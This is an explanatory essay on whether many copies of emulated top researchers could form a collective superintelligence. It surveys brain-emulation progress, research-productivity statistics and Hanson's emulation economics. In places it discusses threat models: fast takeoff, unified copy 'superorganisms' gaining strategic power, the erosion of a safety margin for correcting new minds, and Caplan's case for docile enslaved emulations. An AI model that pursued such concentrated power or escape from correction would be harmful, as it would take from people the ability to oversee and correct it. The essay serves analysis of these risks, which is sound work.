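# Copying Top Researchers as Brain Emulations: How Far Numbers Alone Could Produce Superintelligence

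## What copying an emulated researcher means

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Nobody has done it for a human being. If somebody did, the program could run on many machines at once, like other software, so there could be many copies of a person with rare skills.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory scans a physicist's brain, builds a computer model from the scan, spends some months checking that the model reasons and remembers as she did, and saves its state. One morning, an operator loads the saved state onto 1,000 machines, and 1,000 physicists start work. Each remembers the same childhood and doctoral thesis, and each has in mind the same half-finished calculation from the evening before the save.

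The original is the woman whose brain the laboratory scanned. An emulation is a running model of her brain. A copy is an emulation started from a saved state, with the same memories up to when the state was saved and its own experience afterwards.

### Scan, model, machine

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes emulation as one-to-one modelling of an entire brain's function. Engineers would scan the brain automatically, decode its circuitry and generate a program that could run on a computer, with a real or virtual body attached.

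The scan captures one person's wiring. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, allows about 100 bits to describe each synapse, or roughly 2 petabytes for the whole brain, which would fill about a hundred large hard drives. Collecting this data is harder than storing it. Telling synapses apart takes images with a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and no known method can get that from living tissue. Technicians would have to preserve the brain chemically, slice it thin or swell it in a gel, and photograph it piece by piece. The original physicist would not survive this process, so the 1,000 copies could not consult them.

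Besides a wiring diagram, an emulation needs rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how each synapse strengthens or weakens with use. The fast rules, which operate over milliseconds, are decades-old biophysics. The slow ones, which operate over hours and days, are much less certain, and most brain models so far keep synapse strengths fixed. An emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would be useless for research because it could form no lasting memories. An emulated physicist would keep losing track of her own calculation. Slightly wrong rules would probably have a subtler effect, which the post compares to chronic drug exposure. The emulation would be recognisably similar to the original person, but its learning, mood and personality would have shifted, and all 1,000 copies would share that shift.

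The last requirement is a computer big enough to hold the model and run it at roughly human speed. Each of the first emulations may need tens of thousands of AI chips.

Emulating the physicist's brain doesn't require anyone to understand how the physicist does physics. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), likens the process to porting software, since a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. An emulation would start at human level because it gets its abilities from the brain it reproduces.

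A looser kind of imitation could not replace an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood episode that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none. A model trained on the physicist's papers and letters would have the same limitation, because she never wrote down much of what makes her worth copying, such as her sense of which approach to drop after an hour.

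### What a copy has and lacks

Training a physicist takes most of three decades, but copying an emulated one takes only as long as loading a file onto a free machine. According to Hanson, copies need no upbringing or professional schooling and can start work at once. Each copy also inherits the mistakes in the saved state. If the physicist misremembers a published result, 1,000 copies will misremember it identically and won't notice each other's error.

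Copying a researcher does not copy her circumstances. For simplicity, Hanson assumed that an emulation who agrees to be copied keeps her possessions and exclusive ties, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy starts with none. The copy would also lack the original's laboratory space, instrument time and research students. This may hardly matter to a theorist, but a thousand copies of an experimentalist would have to share one apparatus.

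Copying adds no knowledge at first. The group starts out knowing only what one member knows, though it can do 1,000 working days of thinking per calendar day. It gains new expertise only as the copies diverge, which they begin to do immediately because their experiences differ from the moment of copying. Hanson suspected that a large body of standardised workers might have an advantage in building a reputation in a trade like contract law, but that a family of copies might suffer from its narrow range of thought in trades that depend on creativity, which include research.

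Copying also doesn't speed up any single line of thought. An argument that needs two months of consecutive thinking from one mind still needs two months, however many copies are thinking about something else. Emulations might eventually run at several times human speed, but speed is a separate variable, and holding it near the human pace isolates the effect of numbers.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

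The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in general form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

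The forms suit different tasks. According to the guide, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one person would. Collective intelligence works best on tasks that split into parts people can work on at the same time. Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually produce the others. For instance, a collective of ordinary minds might do the research that leads to faster or better minds.

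Copies running at human speed can only be superintelligent collectively. By Bostrom's definition, the group must far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains, so matching a large research institute is not enough. Big physics collaborations already put thousands of people on a single problem. Initially, the 1,000 copies amount to one more large institute, with an unusually uniform and perhaps unusually able staff, but no particular strength in medicine, law or military planning. Whether a larger or more varied group of copies would meet this standard is an open question.

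The argument for a gentle start is that the first emulation would have only human abilities, so events should unfold more slowly than if engineers built a powerful machine mind from scratch. It might also have human motives because the software derives directly from human brains, a hope expressed in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). People would then have a safety margin, a period in which they could still match the new minds and correct whatever had gone wrong.

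The worry is that if a project can run thousands of copies on the day the first emulation works, the group might be superhuman that same day, even though no copy is smarter than the original researcher.

### From labour economics to takeoff

In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected a sharp transition, but an economic one, in which cheap copying sets off a population explosion among emulations (he called them uploads) and drives wages down. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a systematic engineering roadmap for whole brain emulation. That same year Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued in a guest post on Hanson's blog that a successful project could speed up the transition by copying its own best people and setting them to improve the technology. In a 2010 paper on what he called superorganisms, he added the political argument that groups of related emulations whose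 members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims might act with a unity that no human organisation has.

In his book, Bostrom combined the two lines of thought. He supplied the terms for discussing collective superintelligence and asked whether emulation would really be the safer route.

### How far off a human emulation is

Copying a brain starts with mapping its wiring, and complete wiring diagrams exist only for very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, along with full maps of adult fruit fly brains. The newest map covers the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026). For humans, the largest sample at the necessary resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, a little under a millionth of the brain. People have fully verified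 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Recordings of neural activity lag further behind. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists mapped its wiring almost forty years ago, but no one has yet emulated it faithfully.

Two brain simulations from 2026 fall short of what copying a researcher would require. In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself under the control of 139,255 model neurons wired like a real fly's. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that it cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. In September, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) described in *CerebroSim* a simulation the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses,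 run on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They estimated the large-scale connections from MRI scans but drew the individual synapses at random. To save computer memory, their program can regenerate synapses from a random seed instead of storing them, which works only because no synapse in the model corresponds to a particular one in anyone's brain. They left out learning because, they said, biologists do not yet know enough to set its rules across a whole brain.

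Computing power, then, is no longer the most obvious obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Some of the new funding is going to work other than emulation. Stanford's Digital Brain Project, which The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covered in November, will train an AI model on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people. The model may prove useful to neuroscience, but in the terms above it would be a simulation, and nobody could use it to create a working copy of a physicist.

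Most forecasts put human brain emulation around the middle of the century, but it could come much later. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) gives an optimistic estimate of the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if work on brains of under a million neurons succeeds first. He allows that it could take a further 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts a human brain simulation a few decades away, with simulations of flies and larval zebrafish possible in three to eight years. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) place a functional digital twin of the human brain at their twenty-year horizon.

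Even these dates are too early for copying a particular researcher. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to build it. A copy of a chosen physicist would need her memories and skills, as well as the ability to learn, and Schons considers transferring a whole identity a further, more speculative step.

Strong AI help could shorten all this, but sources disagree about how much. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply through a process with dozens of dependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* accepts the same physical limits but estimates a much shorter wait of about a year or more after AI matches people at most mental work, or six months if nearly everything goes right. The estimates differ mostly because the post assumes that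 superintelligent AI removes every delay that is not physical and that somebody spends on the order of ten billion dollars on parallel equipment.

On that timetable, machines as capable as the emulated physicists would already exist when the emulations arrived, and the post concludes that the emulations would probably matter little. This is a serious objection to counting on emulation, but it doesn't affect the argument about a gentle start or the worry about copies, since neither depends on when emulation arrives.

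### What the answer depends on

With running speed near the human pace, the outcome turns on these quantities:

1. How much more the best researchers produce than merely good ones, which sets the gain from choosing whom to copy.
2. Which people the owners of the hardware would actually copy.
3. How many emulations the first hardware could run, and when the field would reach wage parity, the point at which an hour of emulation costs no more than an hour of the same skill from a human employee.
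4. How quickly copies learn and drift apart, and whether anyone can merge what they have learned.
5. The parallel exponent, written λ, which is the power to which growth models raise the number of researchers. With λ below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery.
6. The cost of coordination and of shared blind spots, and with it the parallel ceiling: the greatest number of researchers whose work existing tools can usefully divide and recombine at one time. Teams of identical AI agents offer some evidence here.
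7. How far the copies could improve emulation itself, and so make room for more copies.
8. How much strategic power a group of copies would hold against everyone else.
9. How much of the safety margin would then be left.

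## How unequal researchers are, and what copying the best would gain

An emulation of a brilliant physicist needs about as much hardware as an emulation of a mediocre one. If each of the first emulations needs tens of thousands of chips, a project has good reason to copy only the best people it can get. The gain depends on how far the best researchers outperform the average. Publication records suggest gaps of a hundredfold or more, but only part of that gap comes from the researcher's brain, which is all that a scan captures.

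### The publication record

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916. He found that the number of people with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one, and that about 60 percent of authors have only one (summarised in Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). For every 100 chemists with a single paper, the rule predicts 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

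Taken literally, an inverse-square law has an infinite mean, because total output is the sum of n × 1/n² for every n, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. The ratio between a star and the average would then depend on how many people one counted. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, found that a curve with a cutoff fits Lotka's chemists better. The cutoff halves the expected number of authors with every 40 additional papers, giving a finite mean of about 3.3 papers. The most prolific chemist had 346, roughly a hundred times the mean.

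The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simpler rule in 1963, under which half the papers in a field come from about the square root of the number of authors. For Lotka's chemists, that would be 83 people. But on Smolinsky's curve, the top 83 wrote only about a fifth of the papers, so Price's rule greatly overstates the concentration in this case.

Larger and more recent datasets are just as lopsided. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of 54 fields, and in every field a power law fitted far better than a bell curve. They tested only those two distributions, so another could fit better than the power law. The main rival is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. It seems to describe most researchers well but the very top less well. Cortés, Perote and Mora-Valencia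 (2016), in *The productivity of top researchers*, fitted it to 18 of the same fields and found that it underestimated output at the top. In agronomy, for example, a researcher needed 15 papers in the leading journals to be in the top 0.05 percent, while the fitted lognormal predicted 6.

### Shockley's product of abilities

Most human performance varies far less than this. The silver medallist in the 2016 Olympic 100 metres finished less than a tenth of a second behind Usain Bolt. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, charted the publications of staff at national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven, found a lognormal curve, and wondered why research was so different.

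His explanation, published in 1957, was that a paper requires success at several separate steps. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Productivity of a Scientist*, list eight: finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, being determined enough to submit the paper, and making the changes the journal requires. Failure at any step means no paper, so a researcher's publication rate is proportional to the product of the eight chances of success.

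Under this model, modest advantages at several steps multiply into a large difference in output. In Wang and Barabási's example, a scientist who is twice as good as a colleague at three of the eight steps, and equally good at the rest, publishes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much. Someone 50 percent better at all eight would publish about 26 times as much, and someone 10 percent better about twice as much. The model also accounts for the lognormal shape, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

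A laboratory that runs emulations on its own hardware might benefit less from these multiplied advantages than a university does. The last two steps concern getting into a journal, which the laboratory could skip. Without them, the researcher who is 50 percent better at every step is ahead by a factor of 11 instead of 26. The laboratory could also give the writing to someone else, which would most help researchers whose weak point is writing. But finding good problems and recognising good results are hard to delegate, and a copy would have both skills.

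### Productivity, luck and Q

Counting papers gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, 2016) instead measured each paper by its citations after ten years. They tried to separate how much a scientist publishes, how lucky the scientist is, and a stable personal factor they call Q. They started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main results come from the 2,887 who had careers of at least 20 years, published at least ten papers, and never went more than about five years without publishing. They also checked their results in six other disciplines.

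Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize in physics for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prizewinning chemistry late in life, after Yale had made him retire. Most physicists publish their most cited paper within 20 years of starting, but Sinatra and colleagues got the same pattern when they shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers. The timing therefore follows from how many papers physicists write at each stage.

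In the model, a paper's citations equal Q × p, where Q is specific to the scientist and p is the project's potential, drawn at random from the same distribution for everyone. A high Q turns ordinary projects into fairly influential papers, and a great paper usually requires both a high Q and a lucky draw. Because Q is calculated from the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, one famous paper barely changes it. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

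Q barely changes over a career. For 95 percent of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would explain. If Q is a property of the brain, an emulation of a physicist scanned at 35 would write papers of about the same quality as one scanned at 60.

In the model, adding a second copy of a scientist would be roughly like doubling that scientist's output, which helps some scientists much more than others. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and writing another 100 would raise that by only 7. With a Q of 10, the best paper can be expected to get about 250 citations, and doubling the output would add more than 50.

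Luck still explains most of the variation between papers. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of luck (p) is 0.93 and the variance of personal ability (Q) is 0.21, so personal differences account for less than a fifth of the total. Over a long career, luck averages out and Q matters more. The same would happen across a large group of copies, as long as they worked on different projects.

### How much depends on one number

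If output is lognormal, the gain from copying the best depends almost entirely on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. A researcher one standard deviation above the median produces 2.7 times as much as the median researcher if σ = 1, and 1.6 times as much if σ = 0.5.

A researcher who is z standard deviations above the median on this scale produces exp(zσ − σ²/2) times the mean. The σ²/2 is subtracted because a few very productive people pull the mean above the median. The one-in-a-thousand researcher has a z of about 3.09, and the one-in-a-million researcher has a z of about 4.75. About 15 million scientists published between 1996 and 2011, so one in a million means about fifteen people.

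| σ | One in a thousand, as a multiple of the mean | One in a million, as a multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (Q alone) | 3.7 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 0.85 (Q and number of papers together) | 10 | 39 |
| 1 | 13 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 400 |

If σ is 0.5 rather than 1, a one-in-a-million researcher is worth fewer than ten average researchers instead of 70. If the planners of an emulation project guessed σ wrongly by that much, they would misjudge the value of the best available person by a factor of seven.

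Two of the rows come from the physicists in the Q model. The variance of log Q is 0.21, which gives a σ of 0.46. Expected career impact is Q times the number of papers, so the variance of its log is the variance of log Q, plus the variance of the log paper count, plus twice their covariance: 0.21 + 0.33 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.72, which gives a σ of 0.85.

Other measures give very different values. *How much does performance differ between people*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the top 1 percent account for from 4 percent to over 80 percent of the total, depending on the field and the measure. For a lognormal, those shares correspond to a σ of about 0.6 and above 3. The review also distinguishes performance measured afterwards from performance that could have been predicted. An emulation project has to choose whom to copy before it sees any results, so the predictable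 part is the one that matters here.

### From output to ability

80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability is not, because success makes further success more likely.

Early success can lead to more success, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. A young physicist whose first paper does well gets a better job, which brings more students and money, and these lead to more papers. Price showed in 1976 that such a process can produce an inverse-square law as a limiting case, so Lotka's curve could in principle arise among people of equal ability. In *Cumulative Advantage*, Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016) used the idea to explain heavy-tailed productivity in 229 datasets covering about 625,000 people, from researchers to athletes and salespeople. They looked for working conditions that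 let early advantages build up ("conductors") or limit them ("insulators"). Research has no ceiling on output, the work is complex and autonomous, and the winners take much of the credit. 80,000 Hours associates all three features with heavy tails.

It is uncertain how strong cumulative advantage is among scientists. *Explorations of Cumulative Advantage Using Data on French Physicists* (2024) followed about 1,500 physicists employed by France's national research centre. The simple patterns that cumulative advantage predicts were weak. But past output still helped predict future output after the analysis controlled for career stage and fixed differences between people, which is hard to explain by talent alone.

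Q has the same ambiguity. It is stable, and in the physics data it identified Nobel laureates better than paper counts or total citations did, but a good position can be stable too. Sinatra and colleagues could not say where Q comes from, and noted that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected a scientist's education or institution. Leaving out individual collaborators changed Q little, which suggests that most scientists don't owe their Q to one gifted partner, but does not show that they would keep it without a laboratory.

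Publication counts can credit researchers for other people's work. The head of a large group may sign 30 papers a year that students and postdocs mostly wrote, and Wang and Barabási mention laboratory technicians with their names on hundreds of papers. They also report that fewer than 1 percent of scientists published every year from 1996 to 2011, and that this group's names are on 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. Because most papers have several authors, these figures don't show that the group did nearly half of science.

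One remedy is to divide the credit equally among a paper's authors, as *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (Petersen, Wang and Stanley, 2009) does, so that each of 100 authors is credited with a hundredth of a paper. This is fairer to people who work in small teams, but it gives the person who had the idea the same credit as the person who calibrated the detector, and an emulation project would very much want to distinguish the two. The paper also reports signs of cumulative advantage in the intervals between a scientist's successive papers in leading journals.

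Some of a top researcher's advantages may come from a position that only one person can hold. A famous physicist, for example, may have first pick of the doctoral students and an early look at other people's unpublished results. One copy of her might inherit some of these advantages, but a thousand copies could not all be first, so they would lose whatever part of her output depends on being ahead of her rivals.

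### What happens when a star dies

Good scientists tend to work with other good scientists, so correlations cannot show how much a star contributes to colleagues' work. A star's sudden death comes closer to an experiment. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After a star's death, collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover.

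The decline is evidence that stars cause some of their collaborators' output. If a star had 50 collaborators, losing 5 to 8 percent of each one's output would be like losing two and a half to four of them entirely. The loss of the star's own work would add to this, but the study was not designed to measure it.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the collaborators' loss followed the boundaries of the star's field of ideas more closely than physical or social distance. If stars mostly supplied money and introductions, we would expect the loss to be greatest among people in the same department or social circle. The finding suggests that collaborators lost a source of ideas, which is a point in favour of copying because a copy would bring those ideas along.

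The effect is still modest, since the collaborators kept more than 90 percent of their output without the star. The study also compares having one star with having none, so it doesn't measure what a second or a thousandth would add. A collaborator who can already ask one copy for advice will gain less from access to another with the same memories.

### Picking winners from their records

If a project copies the scientist with the best record, some of that record will be due to luck, which the copies will not reproduce. This effect, called regression to the mean, is largest for the most extreme records.

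In *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, Kwiek and Szymula traced the careers of about 324,000 scientists in 38 countries, all with at least 25 years of publishing, and compared each with others in the same discipline at the same career stage. Of those in the most productive fifth early in their careers, 60 percent were still there in mid-career. Almost all the others had dropped to the middle group, and 1 percent had fallen to the bottom fifth. If chance alone determined the rankings, 20 percent would have stayed in the top fifth.

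If log output follows a bell curve, a 60 percent survival rate implies a correlation of about 0.75 between one career stage and the next. On the log scale, then, roughly three-quarters of an unusual record's distance from the average persists. But some of that persistence may come from the scientist's laboratory and reputation rather than their brain, so 75 percent is better read as an upper limit on the share that copying could carry over.

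The lognormal formula can account for this. Let r be the share of the variance in log output that would go with the brain to a new setting. When a project picks people by their records, replacing σ with rσ in the formula gives their expected advantage. With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the one-in-a-million scientist has a record 70 times the mean, but her expected output in the new setting is that of 9.5 average researchers.

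A careful project could measure ability far more directly than any publication list does. It could emulate several candidates, give their copies the same problems and equipment, and keep whoever did best. Luck would average out over many trials, and nobody would have the advantage of a better laboratory. The trials would be expensive on early hardware, though, and good research can take years to recognise.

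### How many average researchers one copy replaces

The best starting point is the σ of 0.85 for the physicists' career impact, because it combines the quantity and influence of their work and compares established researchers with one another. Nobody has measured r. At its upper limit of 0.75, a copy of a one-in-a-thousand physicist would do the work of about 6 average physicists, and a copy of a one-in-a-million physicist would do the work of 17. Those figures fall to 3.4 and 7 if r is 0.5, and to about 2 and 3 if r is 0.25.

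An estimate that each copied star would be worth 3 to 10 average researchers seems defensible. This range is based on a judgement that about half of the measured advantage would carry over to a copy, and it leaves some room for a project that is unusually good at choosing whom to copy. A value as low as 2 or as high as 17 would not be surprising.

This is far below the hundredfold gap between Lotka's top chemist and the mean, partly because Lotka's average includes the majority who published once, many of whom may have had no research career. The lower figure compares a star with a competent professional, whom an emulation project would hire or copy if it did without the star. The rest of the difference comes from luck, other people's work and the advantages of a position that not every copy could hold.

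The strongest reason for a higher estimate is that some research depends on the single best result, and many ordinary papers may never add up to it. The Q model allows a rough calculation. A physicist with a Q of 10, about one in 700 of the sample, gets about four times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. But if a project needs one breakthrough, she could be worth a hundred median physicists, because it would take something like that many, with 100 papers each, to match the best paper she can expect from 100 attempts.

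That figure depends heavily on the far tail of the distribution and on the assumption that all of her Q is portable. If only half of her advantage over the median is portable, again on the log scale, the number of colleagues drops from about a hundred to about nine. The calculation also treats each attempt as independent, but copies with the same habits of thought would tend to miss the same ideas. So the range of 3 to 10 is reasonable even for much of the work that depends on rare successes, though a problem that only a handful of living people could solve might well be an exception.

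## Which people an emulation market would copy

A copy of a star researcher may be worth several average researchers, but someone still has to choose to run it. Robin Hanson expects that choice to be made through a market. He argues that if many firms can run emulations and sell their labour, copies of a few hundred people will do most of the world's work. He assumes cheap hardware and light regulation, and he describes the market after it has settled down, so his account applies less well to the first laboratory with a working emulation than to what might come later.

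### How one willing worker fills a trade

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who receives an offer to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could start life in debt for the price of its own hardware. She keeps agreeing, and each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, which pushes the wage down until it reaches the least she will accept. Lawyers who want more than that lose their work. The trade ends up with more lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of her.

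Lawyers' wages would fall even if only one emulated lawyer agreed to be copied and all the others refused. The person copied wouldn't even need to know the trade already, since a copy could borrow money to learn any job that pays enough.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage ends up at the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the same kind of job. The training share falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If training costs $1 million and each copy then works 10,000 hours, a single copy would have to earn an extra $100 an hour to repay the cost, while each of 1,000 copies would have to earn an extra 10 cents. In a research specialty with work for only three people, each copy would have to earn about $33 an hour extra.

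The last term depends on how many rivals there are. In *The Age of Em*, his book on a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks would be enough to bring almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Tweaks are adjustments to an emulated mind, and Hanson allows only a limited set because he assumes that brains remain too poorly understood to redesign. Presumably these numbers are enough because most jobs would then have at least two strong candidates. If hardware and utilities cost $10 an hour, almost no job would pay much over $40.

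Workers with scarce talent would lose most of their extra pay. Lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do the work, but copying can make the most skilled emulation as plentiful as any other. Hanson concludes that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, in a passage from the book quoted on the economics website Econlib.

Small differences in productivity then determine which people are run as emulations. Suppose the best physicist produces 3 percent more per hour than the second best, and an hour of hardware costs $10. As her copies multiply, the price of the work falls until an hour of her work brings in barely more than $10. An hour of her rival's work then brings in about $9.70, which does not cover the hardware. The rival is therefore not run, even though an employer of human workers would hardly notice a 3 percent difference.

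### A few hundred originals

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He describes how unequal clan sizes would be using a tail exponent, α, which measures how quickly large clans become rare. The number of clans with more than s members is proportional to 1/s^α. The exponent also determines whether most members are in large or small clans, because each tenfold increase in clan size changes the total number of members in clans of about that size by a factor of 10^(1−α).

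| Tail exponent | Members in groups ten times as large | Hanson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A tenth as many | Families |
| 1 | Equally many | Firms, cities, nations |
| 0.5 | About three times as many | Brands within one kind of product |

An exponent above 1 means most members belong to small groups, and one below 1 means most belong to a few of the largest. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why he expects the exponent to be below 1 for clans even though it is near 2 for families. People who share a surname today split into many small households that succeed or fail separately. Copies of one person would share a reputation and could govern themselves as a unit, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. He also thinks people would rather deal with a few hundred types of person they know well than with strangers.

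His evidence for the exponent comes from a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. Of the 48 product categories with a statistically significant estimate, 83 percent had an exponent below 1. This support is thin because the data exclude brands with less than 1 percent of their market, average only about 13 brands per category, and apply to people only by analogy.

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) suggested that most emulations might come from about 300 humans. He again spoke of the few hundred most productive humans on the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*. In his book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. This claim is weaker than the one in the talk and compatible with it. Hanson expects emulations who earn wages to earn about the same, so if 300 clans contain most of the workers, the top 1,000 must collect most of the wages.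 The book's figure counts the top-earning clans and is separate from the 1,000 scans that bring wages down, which is a count of people scanned.

Neither figure follows from an exponent, and a single power law would give far fewer clans. With an exponent of exactly one half, the second clan would be a quarter the size of the first and the third a ninth. The largest would contain about 60 percent of all emulations, whereas Hanson expects no clan to exceed about a third. An exponent near 0.7 would keep the largest clan within that limit, but three clans would still make up more than half the population. The total can reach 300 if there are 100 occupations and a different three clans dominate each one. A laboratory that wanted only theoretical physicists would be hiring in one occupation, so its emulations might be copies of only three people.

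### The best and the second best

In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the book's paperback edition posted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated how far the top candidate would lead the next. He assumes 10 billion people whose abilities at a task are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the best is 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. The second is 0.147 standard deviations below the best, the third another 0.075 below that, and the fourth another 0.05. To convert these gaps into output, he assumes that productivity varies as wages do today, roughly lognormally. The best person then produces four to five times as much as the median person, over 3 percent more than the second best, and 5 percent more than the third.

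Even under the harshest competition, the best clan can charge for its lead over the second-best. Hanson expresses this income as leisure. He assumes that an emulation produces the most when it works 70 hours a week, or ten hours a day, and a little over 3 percent of ten hours is 20 minutes. The best workers could therefore take 20 minutes off each day, in addition to the six minutes of breaks per hour that they need to work at their best.

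He thinks 20 minutes is too low, for four reasons:

- Age limits shrink the pool of candidates.
- Most real traits have thicker tails than a bell curve, which widens the gaps at the top.
- Clans may differ in wealth as well as skill. Each of the world's five richest people has recently been about 10 percent richer than the next, and a gap of that size would pay for an hour a day.
- Leading clans may not compete all out. If the top two agreed on wages and competed only with the third, they could take 30 and 10 minutes.

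His final range is two to six extra minutes of leisure per hour of work.

The gaps between the top people would probably be larger in research. In the lognormal formula, σ is about 0.23 if the best person is only four to five times as productive as the median, but the physicists' records gave 0.85. With a σ of 0.85, the same spacing puts the best about 13 percent ahead of the second, or about 6 percent if half of the recorded advantage carries over to a copy.

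The calculation also assumes that copies of the same person do not undercut one another. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that a copy facing deletion would rather work for a cent less than the clan demands, and that a single defector who allows copies of itself is enough to eliminate the clan's margin. Hanson answered that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing in return for a share of their wages, under an enforceable contract, and that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt. His answer doesn't explain how clans would enforce the contracts against a member with nothing to lose. If the reader is right, wages fall to the cost of hardware, but the same people still win the work, because a defector from the best clan has the same abilities as the rest of the clan.

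### Driven workers or docile ones

Hanson expects the winners to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He uses research on which traits go with productivity at work to predict that these emulations would be smart, conscientious, gritty, agreeable and emotionally stable. They would also be more likely than most people to be married, religious and early risers. Many would be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours a day.

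Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks buyers would instead want the most "robot-like" people, who work constantly, have little personal life and serve without complaint. In a review on Econlib, he asked why a market that copies only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity wouldn't choose them.

Caplan (2016) later set out the reasoning in five steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them.
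2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in, and self-interest would guide their choices.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers cannot see how much each one could do.
4. Copying removes that uncertainty. An owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and hold every other copy to that standard with threats of pain.
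5. The arrangement would last, because kindness would become more expensive as the economy grew and because emulations selected for docility would not rebel.

Caplan made the commercial point more simply in another post, at Econlib (2016), where he argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend nothing on forcing them to comply. He can describe all this as a good outcome because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

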